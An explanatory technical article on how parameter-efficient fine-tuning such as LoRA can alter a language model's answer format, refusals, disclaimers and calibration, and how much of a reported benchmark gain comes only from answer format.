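# Side effects of parameter-efficient fine-tuning on refusals, disclaimers, calibration and answer format

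## What is parameter-efficient fine-tuning, and which behaviours can it disturb?

Parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT) customises a language model by training a small set of weights, usually added ones, while the rest stay frozen. Suppose a company uses it to train a chat model on its own customer-service answers. The model now answers questions about late parcels well, but it has also changed in ways the company didn't want. It answers medical questions in two cheerful sentences, leaves out the advice to see a doctor, and declines some requests that it used to accept.

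### Training on examples

The starting point is usually an aligned model, meaning the chat model as its developer released it, which already follows instructions and declines some requests. (A base model is the pretrained network before any such training.) Supervised fine-tuning then needs pairs of a prompt x and a target answer y. The model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it gives every possible next token a probability. Training adjusts the weights so that each token of the target answer becomes more probable, given the prompt and the answer so far. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, write the quantity to maximise as a sum over all examples and all positions t in the answer:

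Σ log P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

This sum includes every token of the answer, so a customer-service reply trains the model on its greeting, length and layout as well as on the returns policy it describes. The sum has no term for prompts outside the training set. If the company's data contain no medical questions or dangerous requests, nothing in the objective penalises changes to the model's answers to them.

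Full fine-tuning applies this procedure to all of the model's weights. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, Hu and colleagues report that this took 1.2 terabytes of memory during training and 350 gigabytes of storage for each customised copy. Their low-rank adapter, LoRA, cut the memory to 350 gigabytes and the weights stored for each task to about 35 megabytes.

### LoRA step by step

A language model does much of its work by multiplying lists of numbers by weight matrices. LoRA freezes such a matrix W and trains two thin matrices, A and B, whose product it adds to W:

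W′ = W + (α/r)BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, the input x is a list of 4,096 numbers. A has r rows, so Ax has only r numbers. B has r columns and expands Ax back to 4,096 numbers. The layer's output becomes Wx + (α/r)BAx, the old output plus a correction. The number r is the adapter's rank, and it limits how many independent directions the correction can take. At rank 16, the correction is a mixture of the same sixteen patterns for every prompt. The constant α sets the strength of the correction. Hu and colleagues fill A with random numbers and B with zeros, so BA is zero when training begins and the model behaves exactly as before.

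W has 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 weights. At rank 16, A and B have 16 × 4,096 = 65,536 weights each, or 131,072 together, which is one trained weight for every 128 frozen ones.

A very low rank can be enough to adapt a model to a task. Hu and colleagues adapted two of the matrices in each of GPT-3's attention layers, which carry information between positions in the text. A rank of 1 gave 73.4% accuracy at turning questions into database queries, and a rank of 64 gave 73.5%. They did not expect such a low rank to work for every task, and named training on a new language as a likely exception. Still, if a rank-1 update can change a model's output that much, a small number of trained weights is poor evidence that the model's other behaviour is unchanged.

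Developers also choose which matrices to adapt. Hu and colleagues adapted only the attention layers. Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues (*QLoRA*, 2023) could not match full fine-tuning of a 7-billion-weight model that way and had to put adapters on all the linear layers. Schulman (*LoRA Without Regret*, Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) reports that attention-only LoRA does worse even with an equal number of trained weights. In Schulman's experiments, LoRA on all layers matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets, but not on datasets too large for the adapter's capacity.

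Freezing W protects the original model only in that a developer can recover it by removing the adapter. While the adapter is attached, the correction applies to every token of every prompt, so a question about ibuprofen passes through the same W′ as a question about parcels. LoRA seems to disturb the model less than full fine-tuning does. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* confirms that it causes less forgetting, but also finds that it leaves strong new directions in the weight matrices, which full fine-tuning does not. Shrinking those directions after training improved the model's fit to text like its pretraining data, with little loss of performance on the trained task.

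### Other methods

LoRA is one of many parameter-efficient fine-tuning methods. *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* (Li, Lu and Liu, 2026) counts 71 supported entries in one version of Hugging Face's widely used PEFT library. Three methods differ enough from plain LoRA to need a description.

Prompt tuning places a few trainable vectors, called a "soft prompt", in front of the input and adds nothing inside the network (Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant, 2021, *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*). For a model with 11 billion weights, five of these vectors contain 20,480 trained numbers in total.

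Bottleneck adapters are small layers added to a model. In *Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning for NLP* (Houlsby, Giurgiu and colleagues, 2019), each adapter projects its input down to a few dimensions, applies a nonlinear function and projects the result back up. Tuning with these adapters scored within 0.4 points of full fine-tuning on a standard set of language tasks, while adding 3.6% to the number of weights.

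QLoRA applies LoRA to a frozen model whose weights are stored in 4 bits each instead of 16. Dettmers and colleagues used it to cut the memory needed to fine-tune a 65-billion-weight model from more than 780 gigabytes to under 48, which fits on a single graphics processor. It is still used, for example to label proteins in *QLoRA Fine-Tuning of Ministral LLM for Sequence-to-Function Protein Annotation* (2026).

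Much of the evidence on side effects comes from full fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, and the effects may differ with adapters. Interpreting a result therefore requires knowing which kind of training produced it.

### Format, refusals, disclaimers and hedges

Imagine a user who asks whether ibuprofen raises blood pressure, and how far to cut a prescribed blood-pressure drug while taking it. A model might answer:

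> **Answer: yes.** Regular use probably raises it by a few points. I can't help with changing your prescription. This is not medical advice; please see a doctor.

The *answer format* is the form of the text, which here is a bold verdict followed by short plain sentences. The same content could be written as a list, a single word or three paragraphs.

A *refusal* is an answer, or part of one, that declines a request, such as "I can't help with changing your prescription." Researchers often track its counterpart, harmful compliance, the share of harmful requests that a model carries out. Refusing is different from being safe. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) scored LoRA-tuned models on both refusal and safety and found that they complied with more requests than they answered harmfully, so some answers engaged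 with a dangerous question without giving dangerous help.

The last sentence of the example is a *disclaimer*, a stock warning that would fit almost any medical answer. "Probably" is a *hedge*, which expresses doubt about one particular claim. The model should omit it if it has good grounds for that claim.

Each of these behaviours can change without the others. Fine-tuning could remove the disclaimer but leave the hedge, or change the layout but leave the refusal to discuss the prescription. None of this requires a change in the model's information about ibuprofen.

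### Calibration

Judging whether "probably" was the right word takes many answers, each with a confidence attached. The confidence may be a number that the model states in its text, or one that a researcher computes from the probabilities the model gives to its tokens. *Calibration* is the agreement between confidence and the share of answers that are correct. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of 100 predictions, each made with a confidence of 0.8, of which 80 should be right.

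The most common summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts the answers into groups of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each group by its size:

ECE = Σ (answers in group ÷ all answers) × |accuracy − average confidence|

The Brier score needs no groups. It is the mean squared difference between each confidence p and the outcome o, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

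Brier score = (1/n) Σ (p − o)²

Lower is better for both expected calibration error (ECE) and the Brier score. In a toy example, model A gives five answers with confidence 0.9 and five with confidence 0.6, and three answers in each group are right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.3 in the 0.9 group and zero in the 0.6 group, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.15. For the Brier score, a right answer at 0.9 adds 0.01 and a wrong one adds 0.81; at 0.6 the amounts are 0.16 and 0.36. The total is 3 × 0.01 + 2 × 0.81 + 3 × 0.16 + 2 × 0.36 = 2.85, and dividing by ten gives 0.285.

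Two more invented models, B and C, also get six of the ten questions right:

| Model | Confidence and results | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | five answers at 0.9, three right; five at 0.6, three right | 0.15 | 0.285 |
| B | ten answers at 0.6, six right | 0 | 0.24 |
| C | five answers at 0.8, four right; five at 0.4, two right | 0 | 0.20 |

B and C both have a perfect ECE, yet B's confidence is useless for deciding which answers to double-check, because it never varies. C's confidence does help with that, and the Brier score reflects the difference. An ECE on its own can therefore flatter a model that has merely settled on one well-chosen number. (With five answers to a group, one more mistake moves the group's accuracy by 20 points, so real tests need far larger sets.)

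### The chat template

The way conversations are formatted also helps explain how training on parcels could affect an answer about medicine. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* explains that a chat model, like any other language model of its type, only continues a sequence of tokens. Software turns a conversation into such a sequence by wrapping each message in a *chat template*, fixed tokens that mark whose turn it is. In many formats, one marker opens the user's turn, another closes it, and a third opens the assistant's turn. Without that last marker, the model may continue the user's message instead of replying. Formats differ even between chat models built on the same base model, and some have no marker for the start of the reply, so the prompt can end with the marker that closes the user's turn.

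At the last token of the prompt, the model computes a hidden state, a long list of numbers derived from all the text so far, and converts it into probabilities for the first token of its answer. In a template that ends with a fixed marker, that last prompt token is the same in every conversation, whatever the user asked. Every training example in the template therefore trains how the model starts an answer after this marker. If a thousand customer-service answers begin with "Thanks for getting in touch", the adapter is trained on that opening a thousand times, after the same marker that precedes the answer to a medical question or a dangerous request.

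There is some evidence that whether a model will refuse is largely settled around the first token it generates. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) studied four open-weight reasoning models as released, without adapters. They trained a linear classifier on the hidden state of the first token each model generated to predict whether the final answer would be a refusal. The classifier reached an AUROC between 0.84 and 0.95. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen refusal gets a higher score than a randomly chosen compliant answer, so guessing gives 0.5. A classifier that saw only the text of the first token did little better than guessing.

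Ri and colleagues also scanned the prompt for the signal and found it weak for most of the length, with a sharp rise near the end. They left the template tokens out of that scan, so their evidence comes from just before and just after the last template token, not from the token itself. Being able to read a decision from a hidden state also doesn't prove that the state causes it. Still, the result makes the end of the prompt a plausible place for a small update to have wide effects.

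### Why the side effects are hard to see

A developer normally checks a fine-tuned model on held-out examples of the task it was trained for. The model's score on those examples can improve while its other behaviours get worse.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained LoRA adapters on four small chat models, using datasets that included school science questions whose target answer is a single letter. The best accuracy of one model, Qwen-3-4B, on these questions rose from 78% to 87%. But when the researchers gave the tuned models safety questions, a Qwen-3-4B checkpoint trained on the science questions answered largely with single characters. A reply of "C" to a dangerous request is neither a refusal nor a helpful answer, and this behaviour cannot be detected from the accuracy figure. Accuracy was generally highest at the end of training, so the checkpoint with the best accuracy, which a developer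 would most likely deploy, has generally also had the most training on the task's answer format.

Comparing methods by task score has the same weakness. Li and colleagues trained two models, with 7 and 8 billion weights, on mathematics and on code using six PEFT methods, and tuned the learning rate for each method. The task scores were often close, but the methods differed more consistently in forgetting, which the team measured as the rise in the model's prediction error on general text. LoRA limited forgetting most reliably, while PiSSA, a variant that starts its thin matrices from the strongest directions of W, often led to more. Published results give developers little help in choosing a method, because only nine of the 64 papers on PEFT methods that Li and colleagues reviewed documented repeated training runs of both the new method and its main rival, with the uncertainty between runs.

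Even prediction error on general text can miss changes in behaviour. It averages over every token in a large body of prose, so a model could stop advising people to see a doctor, or start accepting requests it used to refuse, with hardly any effect on the average. Accuracy can similarly miss differences in calibration, since models A, B and C above all score 60% but are calibrated differently. Finding these changes requires testing both the aligned model and the tuned model on prompts from outside the trained task, with a separate measure for each behaviour.

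## Why does the answer format change first, and how far does the change spread?

The answers in a fine-tuning dataset usually differ in content but share a format. A thousand customer-service replies might deal with late parcels, refunds and broken kettles, but nearly all are short, polite and in English. Nearly every reply therefore pushes the model's weights towards short, polite English, while only the replies about refunds push them towards the facts about refunds.

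The answer format changes first because the training examples keep pushing the weights in the same direction to produce it. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, work out the effect for Adam, a common training algorithm whose steps all have roughly the same size. If successive steps move a weight the same way, the distance it travels grows in proportion to the number of steps. If the direction fluctuates at random, the steps partly cancel and the distance grows only with the square root of that number. After 400 steps, the weight has moved 400 step lengths in the first case and about 20 in the second. Facts aren't random noise, and a model will learn them if it sees them often enough, but it learns the format much sooner.

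### A rank-one illustration

In an invented example, a developer trains an adapter on multiple-choice science questions, and the target answer is always a single letter. The model gives each possible next token a score, and the token's probability is proportional to e raised to that score. Suppose an answer can start only with "The", A, B, C or D. Before training, "The" scores 5, the correct letter 3 and each wrong letter 1, so the model starts with "The" 84% of the time and with the correct letter 11% of the time.

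A training step raises the score of the target token in proportion to the probability it still lacks, and lowers every other score in proportion to the probability that token has. For four questions, one with each correct letter, the pushes are:

| Correct letter | "The" | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.84 | +0.89 | −0.02 | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| B | −0.84 | −0.02 | +0.89 | −0.02 | −0.02 |
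| C | −0.84 | −0.02 | −0.02 | +0.89 | −0.02 |
| D | −0.84 | −0.02 | −0.02 | −0.02 | +0.89 |
| Average | −0.84 | +0.21 | +0.21 | +0.21 | +0.21 |

In the average, the preference for one letter over another has cancelled out. Only the format is left: letters up, "The" down.

A rank-one adapter is enough to store that average. At rank 1, the matrix A in LoRA's formula is a single row a, and B is a single column b. For a hidden state h, the correction is b times the number a·h, which measures how much of the direction a is present in h. Suppose the row a matches something that the chat template's fixed last token contributes to every hidden state, so that a·h is always 1. The adapter then adds the same vector b whatever the user asked.

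LoRA often leaves the model's final layer, which converts hidden states into token scores, frozen. In the LoRA runs of *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) that generated their answers as text, for instance, the adapter could change the answer only through the hidden state. So b has to be a direction that the frozen layer already converts into higher scores for the letters. Say it adds 6 to each of them:

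| Prompt | Chance of starting with a letter, before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Science question with options ("The" 5, correct letter 3, other letters 1) | 16% | 99% |
| Open question about tides ("The" 5, all letters 0) | 3% | 92% |

On the science question, the chance of the correct letter rises from 11% to 70%, although the adapter has added no scientific knowledge. The correct letter's score is still two points higher than each wrong letter's. On the question about tides, the model now picks a letter at random. The same calculation applies to a dangerous request that the aligned model would have refused, so a safety question can also get a one-letter answer.

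The push towards letters also fades once the model has learned to answer with them. When the letters have 99% of the probability, a science question lowers the score of "The" by about 0.01 instead of 0.84, so most of the remaining training signal concerns which letter is right.

How far the change spreads depends on the direction a. If a corresponded to a feature found only in science questions, a·h would be zero for the question about tides and the answer would stay the same. *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models* (2026) gives the general rule for image generators that an adapter doesn't respond to an input at right angles to every direction it reads. But the training data contain no questions about tides, so the objective doesn't favour a direction specific to science questions over one that other questions share.

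Some real adapters work much like this. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, trained rank-64 LoRA adapters on a single layer of Gemma 3 12B. They recorded the vector that the adapter added at each of 40 tokens, half from a training example and half from an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. In the three tasks they plotted, almost all of these vectors lay along the same line. The adapter had room for 64 directions but was in effect using one, even on the unrelated passage. The tasks taught things like a preference for risky options, so the experiment supports the mechanism but doesn't test it on answer format.

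Such a constant shift may occur only when the training data is narrow. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found traces of narrow training in the differences between models' hidden states, but the same analysis found no clear trace of broad chat tuning in three models.

### Format specialization and a two-stage remedy

*Two-Stage LLM Fine-Tuning with Less Specialization and More Generalization* (Wang, Si and colleagues, 2022) introduced the term *format specialization* for when a model overfits to the format of its fine-tuning task and uses that format regardless of the instructions in the prompt. Format here includes the language, length, style, punctuation and capitalisation of the text.

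They used full fine-tuning to train mT5 XXL, a base model with 13 billion weights, on RTE. In this task, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, and the answer is always "True" or "False". During training, they also tested the model on trivia questions, each preceded by a worked example showing what a trivia answer looks like. After 300 steps, 90% of its outputs on these questions were "True" or "False". After 500 steps, over 99% of its outputs were "True" or "False" when it was given an English-to-German translation prompt.

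That is fast in steps, but RTE has only 2,490 training examples and each step used 64, so by step 300 the model had seen each example nearly eight times.

To check that the format came first, the team shuffled the labels so that "True" and "False" were unrelated to the sentences. A model can learn only the format from such data. They then compared the gradients (the directions in which training moves the weights) for the real and shuffled labels on the same inputs. At step 0 the cosine similarity was close to 1, meaning that the gradients pointed almost the same way and the correct answers hardly affected them yet. By step 400, when nearly all outputs were "True" or "False", the similarity had dropped to about 0.2.

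Their remedy lets a removable part absorb the format before the model's own weights can:

1. Freeze the model and train a soft prompt of 100 vectors on the task. The soft prompt learns to make the model answer "True" or "False".
2. Freeze the soft prompt, keep it in front of every input, and fine-tune the model. The answers already have the right format, so there is little left to gain from pushing the weights towards it.
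3. Remove the soft prompt when using the model for tasks with a different format, and put it back for the trained task.

The results on RTE and on trivia with one worked example were:

| Training | RTE accuracy | Trivia, exact matches |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.7% | 17.6% |
| Standard full fine-tuning | 92.1% | 0.2% |
| Two stages | 92.8% | 17.6% |
| Soft prompt and model trained together | 91.0% | 0.8% |
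| Model trained behind a fixed random prompt | 92.1% | 0.8% |

The last two rows show that the order of training matters. Extra trainable vectors don't help if the model's weights can learn the format at the same time, and an untrained prompt doesn't help either.

The two-stage remedy is only partial. Training on English-to-French translation still lowered a summarisation score from 6.4 to 1.5, compared with 0.03 under standard fine-tuning. LoRA also did worse than a soft prompt in the first stage, with a trivia score of about 5% after translation training, against 13.6% for the soft prompt. The second stage in these tests updated all of the model's weights, so the results may not hold for a developer who uses LoRA there.

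### Format learning under reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can also fix the format early, even though it has no target text to imitate. In *WildSci* (Liu, Nathani and colleagues, 2026), small Qwen2.5 chat models generated answers to multiple-choice science questions and received a reward of 1 for the right option and 0 for anything else. The reward had no separate term for format, but an answer without a recognisable option always scored 0, so all the examples again pushed the models towards a readable choice.

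Liu and colleagues tracked how often a program could extract a final answer from a model's responses on a separate benchmark, MMLU-Pro. It succeeded on 88.86% of responses by step 5 and on about 95% within 20 steps. Training doesn't account for all of that. The smaller model already scored 31% on MMLU-Pro beforehand, so a good share of its answers must have been readable from the start. Accuracy kept rising after the extraction rate levelled off, which a better format alone can't explain.

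### How far the change spreads

After training on RTE, mT5 could still answer in that task's true-or-false format but not in other formats. Its scores on translation and summarisation fell to zero, while its accuracy on another true-or-false inference task, which it had not been trained on, rose from 46% to 73%. After training on English-to-French translation, the model answered in French when asked for German.

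Sun and Dredze (2024), in *Amuro & Char*, found a similar pattern with full fine-tuning of OLMo-1B from checkpoints saved at different points in its pretraining. Training on classification reduced scores on tasks that require written text by 61.4% on average. Training on written text changed classification scores by only 0.3%, which was not statistically significant. Part of this asymmetry comes from the scoring. For classification, Sun and Dredze took the label the model scored highest, so a model could not fail by writing its answer in the wrong form. The starting models also scored at about chance on classification, so their scores had little room to fall.

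They also varied the prompt, using the exact training format, a bare input and output, or a readable instruction. At early pretraining checkpoints, the fine-tuned model's score depended heavily on the prompt matching the training format. In the finished Llama3-8B, which was also fully fine-tuned, an instruction worked about as well as the training format, and the bare input and output did worst. More pretraining seems to help a model recognize the task from a description instead of relying on the familiar wording. How far a format change appears to spread therefore depends partly on the test prompts.

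With LoRA, the change in format seems to spread less. Krishna, Naik and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Traits and Cross-Task Transfer*, trained separate rank-64 adapters on nine datasets, starting from the base model Llama 3.2 3B, and tested each on ten tasks. Adapters trained on classification mostly left the length of mathematics and coding answers unchanged, and four of them even slightly improved accuracy on school mathematics. These effects are much milder than mT5's collapse into "True" and "False". LoRA may be the reason, but the model, the prompts and the amount of training also differed.

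Answer length was one of two properties that did carry over. Adapters trained on tasks with written answers often produced answers between the original model's usual length and that of the training data. An adapter trained on code raised accuracy on school mathematics from 9.8% to 19.2%, while one trained on short arithmetic answers reached only 13.4%, even though its subject was closer. Krishna and colleagues suggest this is because the code dataset's longer answers are closer in length to worked solutions. Code might also teach step-by-step working, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

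The other was the balance of labels. Krishna and colleagues trained one adapter on shop reviews in their natural balance, about 20% negative, and another on a set that was 50% negative. On film reviews, the second adapter was biased towards "negative" and scored 57.8%, against 77.2% for the first. It scored higher on detecting toxic text, 50.1% against 39.1%, but both test sets have two equally common labels, so guessing would score about 50%. A developer who balances a dataset to make it fairer may therefore make the model favour a different label on unrelated text.

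A fine-tuned model can apply a learned answer format to problems where the skill learned with it barely carries over. In *SATQuest* (2025), reinforcement learning on logic problems in mathematical notation barely improved performance on the same kind of problem told as a story or written in a machine-readable form. On the machine-readable version, the model tended to produce long, faulty reasoning in the style it had learned for the mathematical one.

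How far an improvement spreads across topics can suggest what caused it. *How2Everything* (2026), which trains models to write how-to instructions, argues that a gain from format should appear across all topics, largely regardless of which ones the training covered. A gain limited to the trained topics is more likely to involve content.

### Format specialization, overfitting and forgetting

Format specialization can happen without overfitting in the usual sense, where a model improves on its training examples but gets worse on new examples of the same task. mT5's accuracy on RTE examples outside the training set rose to 92% while its trivia answers collapsed.

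Capabilities can also decline after the format has settled, without overfitting. Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025), in *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, fully fine-tuned an 11-billion-weight Llama model on a card game in which the player combines four cards to make 24. Format errors stopped falling by checkpoint 50. Accuracy under new rules, which counted the jack, queen and king as 11, 12 and 13 instead of 10, peaked at checkpoint 140 and then declined, even as the model kept improving on unseen hands under the old rules.

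A low score doesn't prove that a model has forgotten something, meaning that it has lost knowledge or an ability. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) points out that accuracy at a single point in training doesn't show whether knowledge has been erased or hidden. Retraining the model briefly can show which happened. In a controlled experiment in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025), accuracy on an old task collapsed within 150 steps of training on a new one. The researchers then retrained the model on half of the old task's data and tested it on the other half. It got nearly 100% right, which would have been impossible if the knowledge had been lost.

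With enough further training, a model can lose an ability that was at first only hidden. Luo and colleagues pretrained a small model on mixed English and French text, then trained all of its weights on English alone. The model stopped writing French long before step 100. When they reintroduced French at step 100, it recovered the language almost immediately, but from about step 1,000 onwards, relearning took nearly as long as it did for a model that had never seen French. They tried to reproduce this delay by fully fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Coder on a single style of indentation or string formatting, but it appeared in only some cases.

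A related experiment on an artificial grammar added a penalty for moving the weights away from their pretrained values. The penalty could preserve the model's internal representations, but the model's output changed just as early as without it. If adapters behave the same way, LoRA's lower rate of forgetting would preserve a model's knowledge without preventing a change in how it answers.

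## How much of a higher benchmark score is only a change of format?

Fine-tuning often changes the form of a model's answers before it improves them, and many benchmark scores depend on that form. MMLU, for example, is a large set of multiple-choice questions with an answer key of letters. The model responds in text, often several sentences long, and a program called an *answer extractor* has to find the letter in that text before comparing it with the key. If the extractor finds no letter, the model normally gets no credit.

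Extractors look for the final answer in different places. Some read only `\boxed{}`, a typesetting command that draws a box around the answer and is common in mathematics data. OpenAI's simple-evals looks for a line such as "Answer: B". The extractor published with the Qwen2.5-Math models generally tries the box first and then searches the text for a letter.

*Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) gives an example from ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. Asked for a runner's average speed, the base model Qwen2.5-7B ended with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s." A version with further training ended with "Anna's average speed is `\boxed{B}`." Both answers are right, but an extractor that reads only the box marks the first one wrong. Over many questions, this makes the second model appear to know more science when it has only learned to put the letter in a box.

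### Scoring the same outputs twice

Lyu's method needs the stored answers of both models to the same questions. It scores them once with an ordinary extractor, h, and once with a fixed extractor, ω, which accepts a clearly stated answer in the box or in the text and applies the same rules to both models. Each extractor gives a gain in accuracy:

g_rep = acc(tuned, h) − acc(original, h)

g_fix = acc(tuned, ω) − acc(original, ω)

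The first is the *reported gain*, and the second is the *fixed-extractor gain*. The *format gain* is the difference between them, and the *format share* is the part of the reported gain that it makes up:

D = g_rep − g_fix

format share = D / g_rep

On 500 ARC-Challenge questions, training raised measured accuracy by 30.6 points with the box-only extractor and by 9.8 points with the fixed extractor on the same outputs. The format gain was therefore 30.6 − 9.8 = 20.8 points, and the format share was 20.8 / 30.6 = 68%.

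Rearranging the formula shows where a format gain comes from:

D = [acc(original, ω) − acc(original, h)] − [acc(tuned, ω) − acc(tuned, h)]

Each bracket is the accuracy a model loses because the ordinary extractor misses some of its right answers. Training produces a format gain when it shrinks that loss. A model that gives very few right answers before training has little to gain this way.

Lyu's models were trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics, and there is no evidence that any of them used adapters. But the formulas don't depend on how a model was trained, and they work for any two models with stored outputs. A developer can therefore run the same questions with a LoRA adapter attached and detached, then score both sets of answers twice on an ordinary laptop.

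### Results for released models

Lyu looked for released models trained by applying reinforcement learning to a public base model without supervised fine-tuning first. The main study covered seven pairs of base and trained models. Four pairs, all from the SimpleRL project and with 7 billion weights per model, showed a clear gain measurable with the fixed extractor. Three started from Qwen2.5 models and one from Mistral.

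The tests used 500 questions each from MMLU, MMLU-Pro and ARC-Challenge. Every model answered under two prompts. One included an instruction to put a single letter inside the box. The other had no instruction about format, although the default system message of two pairs still contained one.

Lyu defines a comparison as one pair of models on one benchmark, with one prompt and one ordinary extractor. The main result pools 46 comparisons. In each of them, the reported gain was clearly above zero, the fixed extractor could read at least half of each model's answers, and the rates at which it could read the two models' answers were within 20 percentage points of each other. The result is the total format gain divided by the total reported gain, so that a tiny, noisy gain in one comparison can't dominate it.

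The average gain was 22.5 points with the ordinary extractors and 4.0 points with the fixed extractor. The pooled format share was 82%, with a 95% interval from 77% to 87%. The interval accounts only for chance in which questions were sampled. Leaving out any one pair or benchmark changed the share by at most about three points.

The trained models put their multiple-choice answers in a box more often than the base models did (58% against 27% of the outputs that the fixed extractor could read). On two mathematics benchmarks, both groups boxed at least 96% of their answers, and scoring with the box-only extractors showed almost no gain from format. Format also accounted for a smaller share of the gain when the prompt asked for a box (79%) than when it didn't (86%), as expected if some base models use a box only when asked.

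The fixed extractor was Lyu's own, so the result might have been an artifact of it. To check, Lyu had two language models read 2,720 of the answers, with a third to settle disagreements. Lyu gave them each question and answer, but not the answer key or the name of the model that wrote the answer. The format share from their readings was 77%, but the sample was too small to distinguish this from 82%. No person has read the answers.

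The result did not hold for a larger model. In Qwen2.5-32B, trained with a reinforcement-learning recipe called DAPO, the format share was 2% over nine comparisons, with an interval from −19% to 20%. The 32B base model already boxed 99% of its answers when the prompt asked it to, while the trained model boxed only 15% without being asked. Before generating these outputs, Lyu had said that a share below 40% would mean the main result applied only to models with 7 billion weights or fewer. Size may not be the reason, though, because this pair of models also came from a different laboratory and used a different training recipe.

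Lyu wrote the prompts and used box-first extractors on benchmarks whose own repositories mostly don't use them, so 82% is not an estimate for any published score. Published scores are still at risk, though. Lyu surveyed 18 releases of reasoning models and found 17 sets of multiple-choice results from outside mathematics and code, 13 of which relied on extracting an answer from generated text.

### Strict and relaxed parsing of models with adapters

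Adapter training also provides direct evidence. In *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) used QLoRA on small chat models. Copies of a model debated mathematics problems, and training then favoured the reasoning that led to the majority's answer. The prompts asked for a boxed answer within 256 tokens.

They scored the results with a strict parser, which accepted only the box, and a relaxed one, which also accepted phrases such as "The answer is A". This is the same subtraction as Lyu's. The last column below divides the format part by the strict gain:

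| Model and benchmark | Gain, strict parser | Format part | Remaining gain | Format share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2B, CommonsenseQA | 59.6 | 38.2 | 21.4 | 64% |
| Qwen2B, GPQA | 16.3 | 4.6 | 11.7 | 28% |
| Qwen2B, MathQA | 21.4 | 5.2 | 16.2 | 24% |
| Llama3B, CommonsenseQA | 11.0 | 5.6 | 5.4 | 51% |
| Llama3B, GPQA | 10.7 | 3.8 | 6.9 | 36% |
| Llama3B, MathQA | 17.0 | 3.0 | 14.0 | 18% |

Qwen2B's starting score on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning with five options per question, was 3.8%. Guessing would give 20%, so a score this low suggests that the parser was missing answers. The relaxed parser raised the score to 42.6%.

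Samanta and colleagues conclude that most of their gains come from better reasoning. The remaining gains in the table are weaker evidence for this than they look, because a relaxed parser can't recover an answer the model never reached. Before training, the 256-token limit cut off 75% of Qwen2B's answers on CommonsenseQA. Samanta and colleagues separately estimate that letting those answers finish would account for 18.6 points of the 59.6-point gain. This may overlap with the share attributed to relaxed parsing, since a cut-off answer can already contain a letter. If the two don't overlap, better answers would account for only 2.8 points.

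On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, both trained models still scored below the 25% expected from guessing, even with the relaxed parser. Much of the remaining gain there could come just from giving more answers that the parser could read. The length limit also mattered on the school mathematics benchmark GSM8K, where Llama3B gained 10.8 points with a limit of 256 tokens but lost 0.2 points with 512. Other gains remained at the longer limit, including 22.2 points for Qwen2B on MathQA, so the training did more than teach the models to answer briefly.

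A strict score can rise without any training. Chudoba, Alyaev and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning Multi-modal LLMs with ART*, used reinforcement learning on school mathematics to train a rank-8 LoRA adapter on LFM2-VL-1.6B, a small model for text and images. The adapter raised accuracy on GSM8K from 21.0% to 60.5%, but placing random text in front of each question also raised the untuned model's score, to 32.4%. Random text can't teach mathematics, so the untuned model could already solve more of the problems than its first score suggested. All of these scores are strict, so it remains unclear how much of the adapter's gain was a change of format.

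Many adapter studies don't report a second, relaxed score, so their gains are hard to interpret. *Dissecting Clinical Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) found that LoRA raised F1, a measure of classification accuracy, by 8 to 12% for most prompts. LoRA also raised the share of well-formed answers above 97%. Without a relaxed score for the untuned models, readers can't tell how much of the F1 gain came from the increase in well-formed answers.

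Scoring a response by its similarity to a reference answer removes the need to extract a final answer, but it can still reward format. *LoRA Fine-Tuned Models for Control Systems Course Q&A* (2026) found that adapters made answers follow the course's vocabulary and order of steps more closely. It warns that a tuned model can still make an algebra error in a derivation that looks complete.

### Missing answers and the choice of extractor

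When Lyu's fixed extractor finds no clearly stated answer, it abstains, and the response counts as wrong. Dropping these questions would be worse, because a model could then raise its accuracy by leaving hard questions unanswered. Over the 46 comparisons, the abstention rates were nearly equal, at 13% for the base models and 12% for the trained ones, but abstentions can make individual comparisons badly misleading.

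The ARC-Challenge example is one of these. The fixed extractor found no answer in 56 of the base model's 500 outputs and 7 of the trained model's. Qwen2.5-Math's extractor found the right letter in 43 of those 56, mostly where the model had written out the whole option on its own line. Those 43 answers are worth 8.6 points of accuracy, so most of the remaining 9.8-point gain was also a difference in format, and the true format share is well above 68%.

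A model's score can also fall because the extractor abstains, meaning that it finds no answer. In a pilot with a Llama-3.1-8B pair, the trained model scored 19 points below its base model on 100 questions when a fixed extractor was used. Training had moved answers to places that the extractor didn't check. When the extractor did find an answer, the trained model was right 75.5% of the time and the base model 73.8%.

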